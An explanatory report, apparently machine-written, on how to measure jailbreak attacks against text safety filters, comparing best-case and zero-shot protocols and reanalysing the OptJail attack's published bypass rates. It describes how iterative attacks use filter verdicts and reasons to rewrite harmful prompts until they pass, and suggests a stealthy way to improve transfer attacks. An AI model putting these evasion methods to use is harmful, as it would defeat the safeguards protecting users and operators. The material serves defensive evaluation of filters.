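# Best-case and zero-shot evaluation of jailbreak attacks on text safety filters

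## Text safety filters and the two ways of testing an attack on them

Companies that offer generative text or image models usually add a text safety filter, which is a classifier, a keyword list or a prompted language model that decides whether a text may pass to or from the generative model. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get forbidden output, typically by rewording the request. If there is a filter, the reworded request has to get past it first. Researchers measure how well an attack gets past a filter by applying the attack to a set of harmful prompts and counting how many pass.

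Researchers can test an attack on text safety filters in two ways. In a best-case evaluation, the attacker optimises the prompts separately against each filter the researchers test. In a zero-shot evaluation, the attacker optimises the prompts once, on one filter or on none, and the researchers run them unchanged on the filter they are testing. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of results for a single attack.

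### Where filters sit, and the main kinds

An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's response before the user receives it. Many systems use both. Microsoft's Azure AI service, for example, runs prompts and completions through a set of classifiers. Some filters read the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, built at the AI company Anthropic because an answer in coded language can look harmless when read without the question. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of these defences, adds a position inside the model, for tools that inspect its internal states or gradients as it runs. Those tools do not work on text alone, so they are mostly outside the scope of this report.

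A filter can block a request without returning a refusal message. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead. A tester who looked only for refusals would count some of those blocks as passes.

Four kinds of filter recur in the literature:

| Kind | How it works | Examples | What it typically returns |
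|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Matches the text against a list of forbidden words | A dictionary of sexual terms | Pass or block |
| Small fine-tuned classifier | A small language model with extra training on labelled texts | Prompt Guard, Detoxify | A score, or only pass or block |
| Fine-tuned guard model | A larger language model with extra training for moderation | Llama Guard, ShieldLM-7B | A verdict, often with a category or reason |
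| Prompted general model | An ordinary chat model with instructions to moderate | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 | A verdict, often with a reason |

Keyword lists take little computation and are easy to inspect, but they miss any wording that isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues note that large language models handle indirect phrasing better but need far more computation.

### Thresholds and false positives

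Most classifiers compute a score for how harmful a text looks. The filter blocks every text whose score exceeds a set value, the decision threshold. *SelfGrader* (2026) states the rule in this form. A lower threshold blocks more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. The share of harmless texts that a filter blocks is its false-positive rate.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones on a set of 970 prompts. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, in front of a small language model, and blocked every prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.50 or more. The share of harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. The share of harmless prompts that it refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The harmless prompts came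 from XSTest, a benchmark built to provoke needless refusals, so the increase would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic.

The threshold's effect depends on the test prompts. On AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt harmful requests, Jev's average score was 0.98, and moving the threshold over a wide range barely changed the result. On the harmful half of XSTest, the average was 0.87, and the number of answered prompts increased sharply as the threshold rose.

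Operators choose their own thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that customers can adjust the severity threshold with a slider, separately for inputs and outputs. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as an adjustable "safety margin", which the company made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Identifying what someone tested therefore requires the filter's version and threshold as well as its name.

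Guard models also differ considerably in how they balance missing harmful prompts against blocking harmless ones. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and blocked 9.11% of harmless ones, while LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models made far more false alarms than misses. A bypass rate reported without a false-positive rate can make a filter look better than it is, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack.

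### Why a pass is not yet a jailbreak

The bypass rate is the share of harmful test prompts for which the attack's version passes the filter. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful output from the whole system, including its filters unless a paper states otherwise. A prompt that passes the filter can still fail to produce a harmful output, because the generative model may refuse, misunderstand the reworded prompt or give a useless answer, or an output filter may block the response. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes, the output passes, and a separate judge model rates the output as harmful.

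The bypass rate and the ASR can differ widely. Wang and colleagues sent 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct through Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. Every prompt passed the filter, a bypass rate of 100%, but the ASR was only 4.4%, the same as with no filter. The ASR was low because of the model's own safety training. A reader who saw only the ASR might credit the filter, while one who saw only the bypass rate might conclude that the whole system was unprotected.

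An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. When they asked the questions using two filter-evading attacks, its score dropped to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

ASR also depends on how a study decides that an output is harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any non-refusal as an answer; when one of them read a random sample of 40 such answers to harmful prompts, 34 contained harmful text. Wang and colleagues accept only the top mark, 5 out of 5, from a GPT-4o judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, counts any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the resulting computer code does not run. A bypass rate does not depend on these choices because it measures only whether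 the filter blocks, which is one reason to report it despite its limits.

### The two procedures, step by step

An invented example has one attack, two filters (A and B), and ten harmful prompts that both filters block in their original wording. The attack may make up to 20 attempts per prompt, a limit called its query budget.

The best-case evaluation goes as follows.

1. The tester submits the first prompt to filter A.
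2. If A blocks it, the attack uses A's answer to write a new version and submits that, until a version passes or the 20 attempts run out.
3. The tester does the same with the other nine prompts and counts the passes. Suppose there are nine: 90% on A.
4. The tester returns to the ten original prompts and runs the whole procedure again with B in place of A. Suppose eight pass: 80% on B.

The zero-shot evaluation starts in the same way and then parts company.

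1. The tester optimises the ten prompts on A, which is now the source filter, and keeps the last version of each.
2. The tester submits these ten versions to B, the target filter, once each and without revision.
3. The tester counts the passes. Suppose there are five: 50% on B.

Filter B has two valid bypass rates, 80% and 50%, from the same attack and the same ten prompts. An attacker who can practise on B should expect a rate of about 80%, and one who can practise only on A should expect about 50%.

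The zero-shot figure can also change depending on which prompts are counted. One of the ten prompts never got past A. If the tester drops it before testing B, the result is five out of nine, or 56%. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports transfer between language models this way, as a percentage of only the prompts that worked on the source model.

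Best-case and zero-shot tests give the same result for a non-iterative attack, which produces fixed prompts without consulting any filter, because the tester has nothing to optimise. The results can differ for an iterative attack, which uses the filter's answers to revise a prompt. Benchmarks often include both types. Of the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues ran, three were fixed sets of prompts and three more adjusted their prompts to the guarded model but not to the filter, so all six were zero-shot tests of the filter. Only the remaining three produced different prompts for different filters.

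### What the attacker gets back from the filter

"Optimise" can mean working with very different amounts of feedback. An attacker using a fixed list of prompts gets none. Some attackers see only the verdict, pass or block. A score is more useful because it can show that a revision brought the prompt closer to passing, even though the filter still blocked it. A written reason is more useful still, and may identify the offending part of the prompt.

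Deployed filters give several kinds of feedback. Microsoft returns a severity level and a "filtered" flag for each category of harm. OpenAI's Moderation API, a public service for classifying text, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against reading this score as a probability. In June 2026 the blogger Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic announcement that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the verdict and a written reason if the filter is a language model, and possibly only the verdict if it is a simple classifier.

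In a best-case test, the attack gets feedback from the filter it is tested on. In a zero-shot test, any feedback comes from the source filter, if there is one, and the researchers record the target's verdicts without returning them to the attack. Two best-case figures in the same table may reflect different amounts of help, because an attack that uses GPT-4.1's explanations gets more help than the same attack against a keyword list.

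*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have to the target system: its full internals, including gradients; its output scores; or only its final output.

### "Best case", "zero-shot" and their neighbours

"Best case" means best for the attacker. Security researchers who write about "worst-case robustness" take the defender's point of view, but the two terms are not quite interchangeable. Worst-case robustness, as Nasr and colleagues use the term, concerns the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computation. A best-case bypass rate describes one attack with one budget, so a better attack might bypass the same filter more often. Budgets also vary widely. In experiments by Chao and colleagues, their own attack could make at most 90 queries per request, while a rival method used about 256,000.

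"Zero-shot" has several meanings, and a single paper may use more than one. Here it means that the attack prompts were not adjusted for the filter they are tested on. Xin and colleagues apply the term to the filter instead. Their "zero-shot detectors" are general language models that sort harmful from harmless text with no training for the task. HarmBench's "Zero-Shot" attack generates prompts without optimising them on the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) allows only one query to the target model in its strictest "zero-shot" setting. Under that limit, its attack succeeded on 72.69% of requests to one Llama model, compared with 100% when it could use about three queries on average.

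The terms "static" and "adaptive" overlap with "zero-shot" and "best case". A static attack exists before the defence is known, while an adaptive attack changes to counter that particular defence. The two distinctions often match, as when fixed prompts run on a new filter are both static and zero-shot. But if a tester runs an off-the-shelf, generic optimiser against filter B without considering how B works, the evaluation is best-case by the definition above, though Nasr and colleagues would not call it adaptive. Conversely, an attacker who has studied how guard models fail in general might design prompts for B without ever querying it. The procedure is then zero-shot, though the attack is adaptive in spirit because the prompts were designed for B.

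The older terms "direct" and "transfer" come from tests on language models. A direct attack optimises its prompts against the model it is scored on, while a transfer attack reuses prompts optimised against another model. When the system also includes a filter, these labels are unclear unless one specifies which component supplied the feedback. Chao and colleagues optimised prompts directly against the model Vicuna, then ran them on Vicuna behind a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, and the success rate fell from 88% to 81%. The attack was direct with respect to the model but zero-shot with respect to the filter, which had played no part in the optimisation.

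### What "97% bypass on filter X" leaves open

If a paper gives this figure but omits the protocol, the reader learns that nearly every test prompt has a rewritten version that passes X, at whatever threshold X had at the time. This already shows a weakness in X, but the reader can't tell who could find those versions.

If the 97% figure is zero-shot, the attacker prepared the prompts without access to X, so keeping the filter secret or limiting queries would offer little protection. If it is a best case, the attacker may have needed dozens of X's answers for each prompt, and an operator who suspends accounts after a few blocks might see a much lower rate. A best-case rate of 3% is evidence that X is robust, at least against that attack and budget, but a zero-shot rate of 3% may only mean that the prompts suited some other filter.

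Readers can't tell from a bypass rate alone which protocol was used. Chen and colleagues report a 97.0% bypass rate for GPT-4.1 as a filter in both their zero-shot and best-case tables.

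## What each protocol measures, in formal terms

A bypass rate depends on the filter used to develop the attack, the filter used to test it, and the number of attempts allowed. This section uses separate notation for each.

### The bypass rate as a function of source, target and budget

Take one attack and a set of n harmful prompts. Let s be the source filter, t the target filter, and Q the query budget, which here is the number of times the attack may query s for each prompt. For a prompt x, the attack works on s and ends with one final version, a(x; s, Q). The bypass rate is the share of these final versions that t lets through:

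B(s, t, Q) = (number of prompts x for which t passes a(x; s, Q)) / n

The best-case rate for filter t is B(t, t, Q). A zero-shot rate is B(s, t, Q), where s and t are different filters. In the earlier invented example, where s is filter A and t is filter B, B(t, t, 20) was 80% and B(s, t, 20) was 50%.

Q is the number of queries to the source. In a zero-shot test, the target receives one text per prompt, regardless of Q. A best-case rate and a zero-shot rate with the same Q therefore involve the same search effort but very different numbers of queries to the target.

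Running one attack against each of k filters and testing the resulting prompts on all k gives a k × k transfer matrix, with the best-case rates on the diagonal and the zero-shot rates off it. Some papers reduce the zero-shot rates to one number. Chen and colleagues, for example, define a transfer bypass rate as the mean over several target filters. A mean of 70% over three targets could come from three rates of 70%, or from two rates of 100% and one of 10%.

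The formula doesn't require the final version to keep the original prompt's meaning, so an attack that turned every prompt into a question about the weather would score 100%. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues report a separate similarity score next to the bypass rate. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) describes an attack on text-to-image models that checks similarity during its search. The attack scores each image for its resemblance to the original prompt and tries to push that score above a set value.

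### Why the best case should be higher

An attacker who can query t can do everything an attacker without that access can do, such as preparing a text on s, and can also revise the text if t blocks it. So the best possible attack with access to t can't do worse than the best possible attack without it.

That argument is about the best possible attacks, while B(t, t, Q) describes one particular attack. For a particular attack, the inequality

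B(t, t, Q) ≥ B(s, t, Q)

is only an expectation, and it needs some conditions. The attack, the prompts and the counting rule must be the same on both sides. The budgets must match, since ten queries to t may well achieve less than 500 queries to s. The search also has to work on t, which means that t's answers must contain something useful and the attack must be able to use it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned the expectation into a routine check for people who test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Its checklist asks testers to confirm that transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks with full access to the defended model. It also recommends comparing attacks example by example. A best-case rate of 80% and a zero-shot rate of 50% fit the expectation on average, but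 if a tenth of the prompts passed only in the zero-shot test, the search on t missed versions that would have worked.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), a study of image classifiers, expresses the gap as a single ratio. Translated to filters, let w be the share of prompts that t blocks in the best case and b the share that it blocks in the zero-shot test. The ratio is

γ = (b − w) / w

In the invented example, w is 20% and b is 50%, so γ is 1.5. A negative γ means b is smaller than w. For weak filters, the ratio can make a small difference look large. A filter that blocks 2% in one test and 4% in the other gets a γ of 1. The difference in percentage points is easier to read.

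### When the order reverses

The order can reverse when the target gives poor feedback. Suppose s returns a score and t returns only pass or block. On s, the attack can use the score to find small improvements and ends with a well-disguised text. On t, every early version gets the same answer, so the attack has no guide for its changes and runs until its budget is exhausted. The texts from s may then pass t more often than those prepared on t itself.

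A badly guided search can do worse than random guessing. *SneakyPrompt* tests several search methods against the filter built into Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Random search eventually got every prompt past the filter. A "greedy" search, which chose candidates by its own similarity measure instead of the filter's answers, succeeded on only 78.21% of prompts.

An example from image recognition shows how a weak search can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner designed their first attack with full knowledge of this detector, but it still caught 60% of the images. The optimiser had made little progress because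 the mathematical objective they gave it varied too much in scale. With a different objective, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that when attacks without access to a model's internals beat attacks that have it, the defence may be spoiling the gradient, the signal an optimiser follows to improve its input, without removing the weakness. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access, and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

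Most attacks on text filters use no gradients, but the same diagnosis applies. If the zero-shot rate for a target t exceeds its best-case rate by more than chance would explain, the best-case search was probably too weak, and the best-case rate understates what an attacker with access could do. A simple repair is to submit the texts prepared on other filters to t as extra attempts and count a prompt as a success if any version passes. As long as t answers consistently, the best-case rate then cannot fall below the zero-shot rate.

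### Attempts, feedback and selection

An attack optimised per filter gets more attempts at that filter and can use the filter's responses, and the tester may choose the best result afterwards. All three advantages raise the success rate, but only the use of feedback adapts the attack to the filter.

More attempts raise the best-case bypass rate even if the attack learns nothing from its failures. Suppose each rewording passes with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N rewordings passes is then 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for fifty. With fifty attempts, a filter that stops nine rewordings out of ten would therefore have a best-case bypass rate of 99.5%.

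Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts. Suppose the 0.1 is an average over prompts, half of which pass with probability 0.2 per attempt and half of which never pass. Ten attempts then succeed on about 45% of prompts, and fifty on almost 50%, the maximum.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models this for attacks that send a language model many random variations of one prompt. The formula calculates the chance that at least one of N variations succeeds for each prompt, then averages over prompts. Putting the average probability for a single variation into the simple formula would overestimate the success rate, as in the example above. After fitting five parameters for a model, Biroli could predict the success rate at 10,000 variations from data on the first 100. The formula doesn't cover iterative attacks, because their attempts depend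 on one another.

The success rate rises with the number of attempts, so a result at a single budget is only one point on a curve. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot success against the number of iterations and to check that doubling the iterations no longer increases it.

A tester can isolate the effect of feedback by comparing an attack that uses the target's answers with a blind one that gets as many attempts. *SneakyPrompt* comes close to this comparison. Its random method used the filter's answers only to decide when to stop, and needed an average of 1,094 queries per prompt to reach a 100% bypass rate. Its main method, which learned from the answers, also reached 100% but averaged 9.51 queries. Feedback therefore made no difference to the bypass rate when the random method had no query limit, but under the main method's limit of 60 queries, the random method would presumably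 have failed on most prompts.

Results can depend on selection even when the attack is written without querying the target. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used six language models to write 3,600 rewordings of 100 forbidden image prompts, without querying the image generators. Each rewording was submitted once to DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model. Of the rewordings by the most successful language model, 76.6% passed. If the researchers had instead counted the prompts with at least one successful rewording from any of the six models, the rate could have been close to 100%, because each prompt had 36 rewordings on average.

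In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) drew ten responses to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge model score them for harmfulness. They report both the mean score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score, which they use to measure its success.

A tester can also select the best result after the runs are over. Suppose five settings of an attack are equally good, with a true bypass rate of 80%, and the tester tries each on its own set of 200 prompts. The highest of the five results will average about 83% by luck alone. If the tester does this for every filter in the best-case table but uses a single setting for the zero-shot table, the selection inflates the gap between the tables. Carlini and colleagues do recommend selecting the strongest of several attacks on each example and then averaging. This describes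 an attacker who tries every attack, so the budget should include the queries of all of them.

### When the attack stops at the first pass

Many iterative attacks stop as soon as the filter lets a version through, and the tester counts that same verdict. This does no harm if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. If the answer varies, the search will tend to stop on a version that passed by chance and might be blocked if submitted again.

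In an extreme case, an attack resubmits the same text, unchanged, up to 20 times to a filter that passes it 10% of the time. At least one submission passes in 88% of such attacks, so the tester records a bypass rate of 88%, although the text is no better disguised than at the start and still has a 10% chance of passing next time. To measure that 10%, the tester has to resubmit the final version and count only the new verdicts.

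*SneakyPrompt* reports results both ways. The "one-time" rate is the share of prompts for which the search ended in a pass. The "re-use" rate is the share of passes when the successful versions are resubmitted. The re-use rate excludes prompts for which the search failed, so the last column below multiplies the two rates to give the expected share of all prompts that pass on resubmission.

| Filter | What it examines | One-time | Re-use | Product |
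|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 78.84% | 100% | 78.84% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | Generated image | 100% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | Generated image | 100% | 71.52% | 71.52% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | Unknown | 57.15% | 100% | 57.15% |

The drop occurs for filters that examine the image. Stable Diffusion uses random numbers to generate each image, so the same prompt gives a different image each time, and the next one may not pass. The keyword list and the text classifier read only the prompt, so a prompt that gets through once will keep getting through until someone updates the filter. The one-time rate therefore needs no correction for text filters. The attack never got past the text classifier on about a fifth of the prompts, so the classifier's 100% doesn't show that it is weaker than the built-in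 filter.

A retest can also separate attacks with similar one-time rates. On the built-in filter, TextFooler, an older method for fooling text classifiers, had a one-time rate of 99.20%, almost the same as the main *SneakyPrompt* method. Its re-use rate was 29.01%, compared with 69.35% for the *SneakyPrompt* method.

The May 2023 version of *SneakyPrompt* has the same figures for these filters as the final version, but it defines the bypass rate as successes divided by total queries. For an attack that averaged 9.51 queries per prompt, that formula can't give more than about 10.5%. A rate of 100% makes sense only under the final version's definition, which divides by the number of adversarial prompts.

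Prompted language models are the text filters most likely to need a retest, because they usually generate their answers with some randomness. Testers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but Angell and colleagues point out that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying responses even then.

*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* includes a retest of this kind on DALL·E 3, which uses a language model to screen prompts. The researchers resubmitted 180 rewordings ten times each. Half passed every time, and all passed at least six times. The filter's decisions varied, but a rewording that had passed once usually passed again. For the writer model with the 76.6% one-time rate, the re-use rate was 98.0%. The increase comes from selection, because the researchers had chosen the 180 for the quality of their images, and a blocked rewording produces no image.

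Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants a single harmful output and can keep trying needs only one pass, while one who wants to publish a prompt for others needs it to pass repeatedly. But if the filter's answers to the same text vary, a tester needs the retest to compare the two protocols. A zero-shot test gives each text one fresh verdict, while a best-case test without a retest counts the verdict that stopped the search, so part of the gap between them may be due to chance.

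### Sampling error

A bypass rate B measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(B(1 − B)/n). With 200 prompts, that is 1.2 percentage points at a rate of 97% and 2.6 points at 83.5%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Symmetrical intervals are a poor fit close to 100%, where Wilson's method is better. For an observed 97%, it gives a 95% interval of 93.6% to 98.6%. When all 200 prompts pass, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, but a true rate of 98.5% would produce 200 passes about one time in twenty.

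The formula assumes independent prompts, so repeated submissions of the same prompt don't each count as a full observation. The 1,800 submissions in the DALL·E 3 retest came from only 180 rewordings, and ten verdicts on one rewording provide less information than verdicts on ten different rewordings. The formula also leaves out randomness in the attack itself. An attack that makes random choices may reach different rates on the same prompts from one run to the next, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

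Comparing two rates on the same prompts is usually more precise than comparing rates on different prompts. Suppose an attack gets 120 of 200 prompts past a filter in the best case (60%) and 110 of 200 in the zero-shot test (55%). If the tests used different prompts, the standard error of the five-point difference would be 4.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If both tests used the same 200 prompts, and 108 passed in both, 12 only in the best case, and 2 only in the zero-shot test, the standard error would be 1.8 points. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time if prompts were equally likely to pass under either protocol.

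The gain from using the same prompts in both tests comes from the prompts on which the tests agree. Some prompts are easier to disguise than others, and with separate samples, one test may get more of the easy ones. Sharing prompts removes that source of error. Two percentages aren't enough to do this calculation. Readers also need the results for each prompt, or at least the number that passed in only one of the tests.

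### Where the distinction comes from

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers now apply this principle to defences in general. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret, as with an encryption key, only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A text filter's blind spots fit these conditions badly, because the operator can't replace them quickly and every verdict reveals a little about them. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the best-case rate describes the filter, while a low zero-shot rate may partly reflect the attacker's ignorance.

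Carlini and Wagner used a version of this distinction in their 2017 tests of detectors, following a 2013 scheme by Biggio and colleagues. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector.

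On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from a zero-knowledge attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more. For the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner trained a second copy of the defended model on different data, attacked the copy, and ran the resulting images on the original, where 98% succeeded. This was a zero-shot test with a source very similar to the target, and its success rate was almost as high as the best case.

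*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives similar before-and-after figures for defended image classifiers. One defence kept 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation but fell below 10% under stronger attacks, and another fell from 36% to below 1%. The paper also explains that transfer tests can mislead because their success depends heavily on how similar the source and target models are. A defence that merely gives a model different weaknesses can therefore look robust to attacks prepared on the undefended model.

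In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included this zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and regretted not saying so explicitly. Nasr and colleagues have since extended Kerckhoffs's principle to computing power by assuming that the attacker has plenty of it.

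The 2019 verdict seems too strict for text filters. Jailbreak prompts circulate online, so an operator has good reason to want to know whether prompts written for another system will get past a new filter, which a zero-shot test measures directly.

The tester's choice of source also matters, as Angell and colleagues found for language models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. They measured similarity by checking whether two models' internal representations grouped the same harmless prompts together. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

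Angell and colleagues then made a source model more similar to the target by training it to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts. Jailbreaks prepared on the source afterwards worked better on the target. The experiments tested language models, so the effect on separate filters is an open question. If it holds there too, an attacker could improve a zero-shot attack by sending the target only harmless text, which would give the operator little reason for suspicion.

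## One attack measured both ways: the OptJail study

OptJail is an automated attack on the filters around text-to-image models. *GhostPrompt* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it under that name in May 2025, and a 2026 revision renamed it OptJail. The revision contains zero-shot results, results described as optimised separately for each filter, and a small transfer matrix. For three filters, the matrix shows directly how much the choice of protocol changes the bypass rate. The other tables are harder to use for this comparison because their zero-shot and per-filter rates are identical.

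### The prompts, the filters and the attack

The test set, NSFW-200, has 200 descriptions of sexual scenes, which GPT-3.5 wrote from Reddit posts. Each prompt therefore counts for half a percentage point in the results. Chen and colleagues tested six text filters: a keyword list; a small classifier built on the language model DistilBERT and trained on Reddit data; Detoxify, a small classifier for toxic language; the guard model ShieldLM-7B; and two general models prompted to moderate, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

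ShieldLM, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions, which asked for a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial and a short reason. GPT-4.1's 97% bypass rate therefore applies to the model with those instructions, and OpenAI's own moderation service might do better or worse. The rate also depends on whether "controversial" counts as a pass.

The attack has no access to the filter's internals. It makes up to 50 attempts per prompt, and a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes the new versions of the prompt. That model receives the filter's verdict, any reason the filter gives, up to ten recent failures, and a score for how well the generated image matches the original prompt. The score comes from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The search stops when a version passes the filter and its image scores at least 0.26. A separate stage of the attack targets image filters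 and doesn't change the text bypass rate.

The attack first submits the original prompt and rewrites it only if the filter blocks it, so the bypass rate presumably includes harmful prompts that the filter would have missed anyway. The rate also doesn't measure whether the image matches the original prompt. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in *CIPHER* to reimplement eleven published attacks on image generators. They define one measure for bypass alone and another for bypass with a CLIP score of at least 0.26.

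### One set of rates with two descriptions

Chen and colleagues optimised the prompts for the zero-shot table on ShieldLM alone, then ran them on the other filters. In a second table, they compare OptJail with seven earlier attacks and describe the OptJail results as optimised per filter. The table below sets these rates beside the others they published for the same filters.

| Filter | 2025 version | 2026, zero-shot | 2026, per filter | 2026, diagonal of matrix | 2026, five runs (mean ± standard deviation) |
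|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | – | 100.0 ± 1.1% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% | – | 31.0 ± 2.3% |
| Detoxify | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | – | 97.5 ± 1.2% |
| ShieldLM-7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0 ± 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 87.5% | 83.5 ± 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.0 ± 1.0% |

The match for ShieldLM is expected because ShieldLM is the source filter, so its entry in the zero-shot table is already a best-case rate. The other five matches need an explanation. In the repeated runs, the rates had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.3 points. With that much variation, two separate runs on one filter would agree to the nearest half point only about one time in ten, even if the protocol made no difference, so five exact matches from separate runs would be very unlikely.

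The transfer matrix suggests that the shared rates are zero-shot. It shows that 97.0% of the prompts optimised on ShieldLM pass GPT-4.1 and 83.5% pass DeepSeek-V3, the same rates as in the two tables. Prompts optimised on the target filter pass more often, at 97.5% for GPT-4.1 and 87.5% for DeepSeek-V3. *GhostPrompt* had also called the 97.0% and 83.5% evidence of zero-shot generalisation, although it used the same 83.5% when comparing the attack with earlier ones. The revision's list of research materials also supports the zero-shot reading, since it has one file of 200 OptJail prompts, and optimising against six filters would normally produce six sets.

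The five-run results support the opposite reading. They give a separate average query count for each filter, from 4.1 for the keyword list to 12.7 for the DistilBERT classifier, which makes sense only if the attack ran against each filter in turn. But the means for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are again 97.0% and 83.5%, while the diagonal of the matrix shows 97.5% and 87.5%.

These means also have problems. If each run used all 200 prompts, a five-run mean could be any multiple of 0.1, but all six means are multiples of 0.5, as single-run results would be. The keyword list's mean of 100.0% is also impossible with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, because no run can exceed 100%. The standard deviations may still be a fair guide to how much the results vary, but the means add little to the evidence.

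The current, revised version doesn't explain why the rates match. The simplest explanation is that the comparison table reuses the results for prompts optimised on ShieldLM. If so, the best-case rates for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are those in the matrix, and the keyword list, the DistilBERT classifier and Detoxify have no separate best-case rates. Quoting 83.5% as DeepSeek-V3's best-case rate would then understate it by four points.

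### The transfer matrix

The matrix covers only the three language-model filters. Rows are source filters and columns are target filters.

| Source | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | ShieldLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| ShieldLM | 83.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The three best-case rates average 94.7% and the six zero-shot rates average 90.3%, a difference of 4.3 points before rounding. The best-case rate is the highest in all three columns, as theory predicts. If the source made no difference, this would happen about one time in 27, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that access to the target helps.

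The individual gaps range from 0.5 to 7.5 points. The last column below gives the standard error each gap would have if the two protocols had used different prompts.

| Target | Source | Best case | Zero-shot | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | GPT-4.1 | 99.0% | 92.5% | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| ShieldLM | DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | ShieldLM | 97.5% | 97.0% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
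| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ShieldLM | 87.5% | 83.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 | 3.7 |

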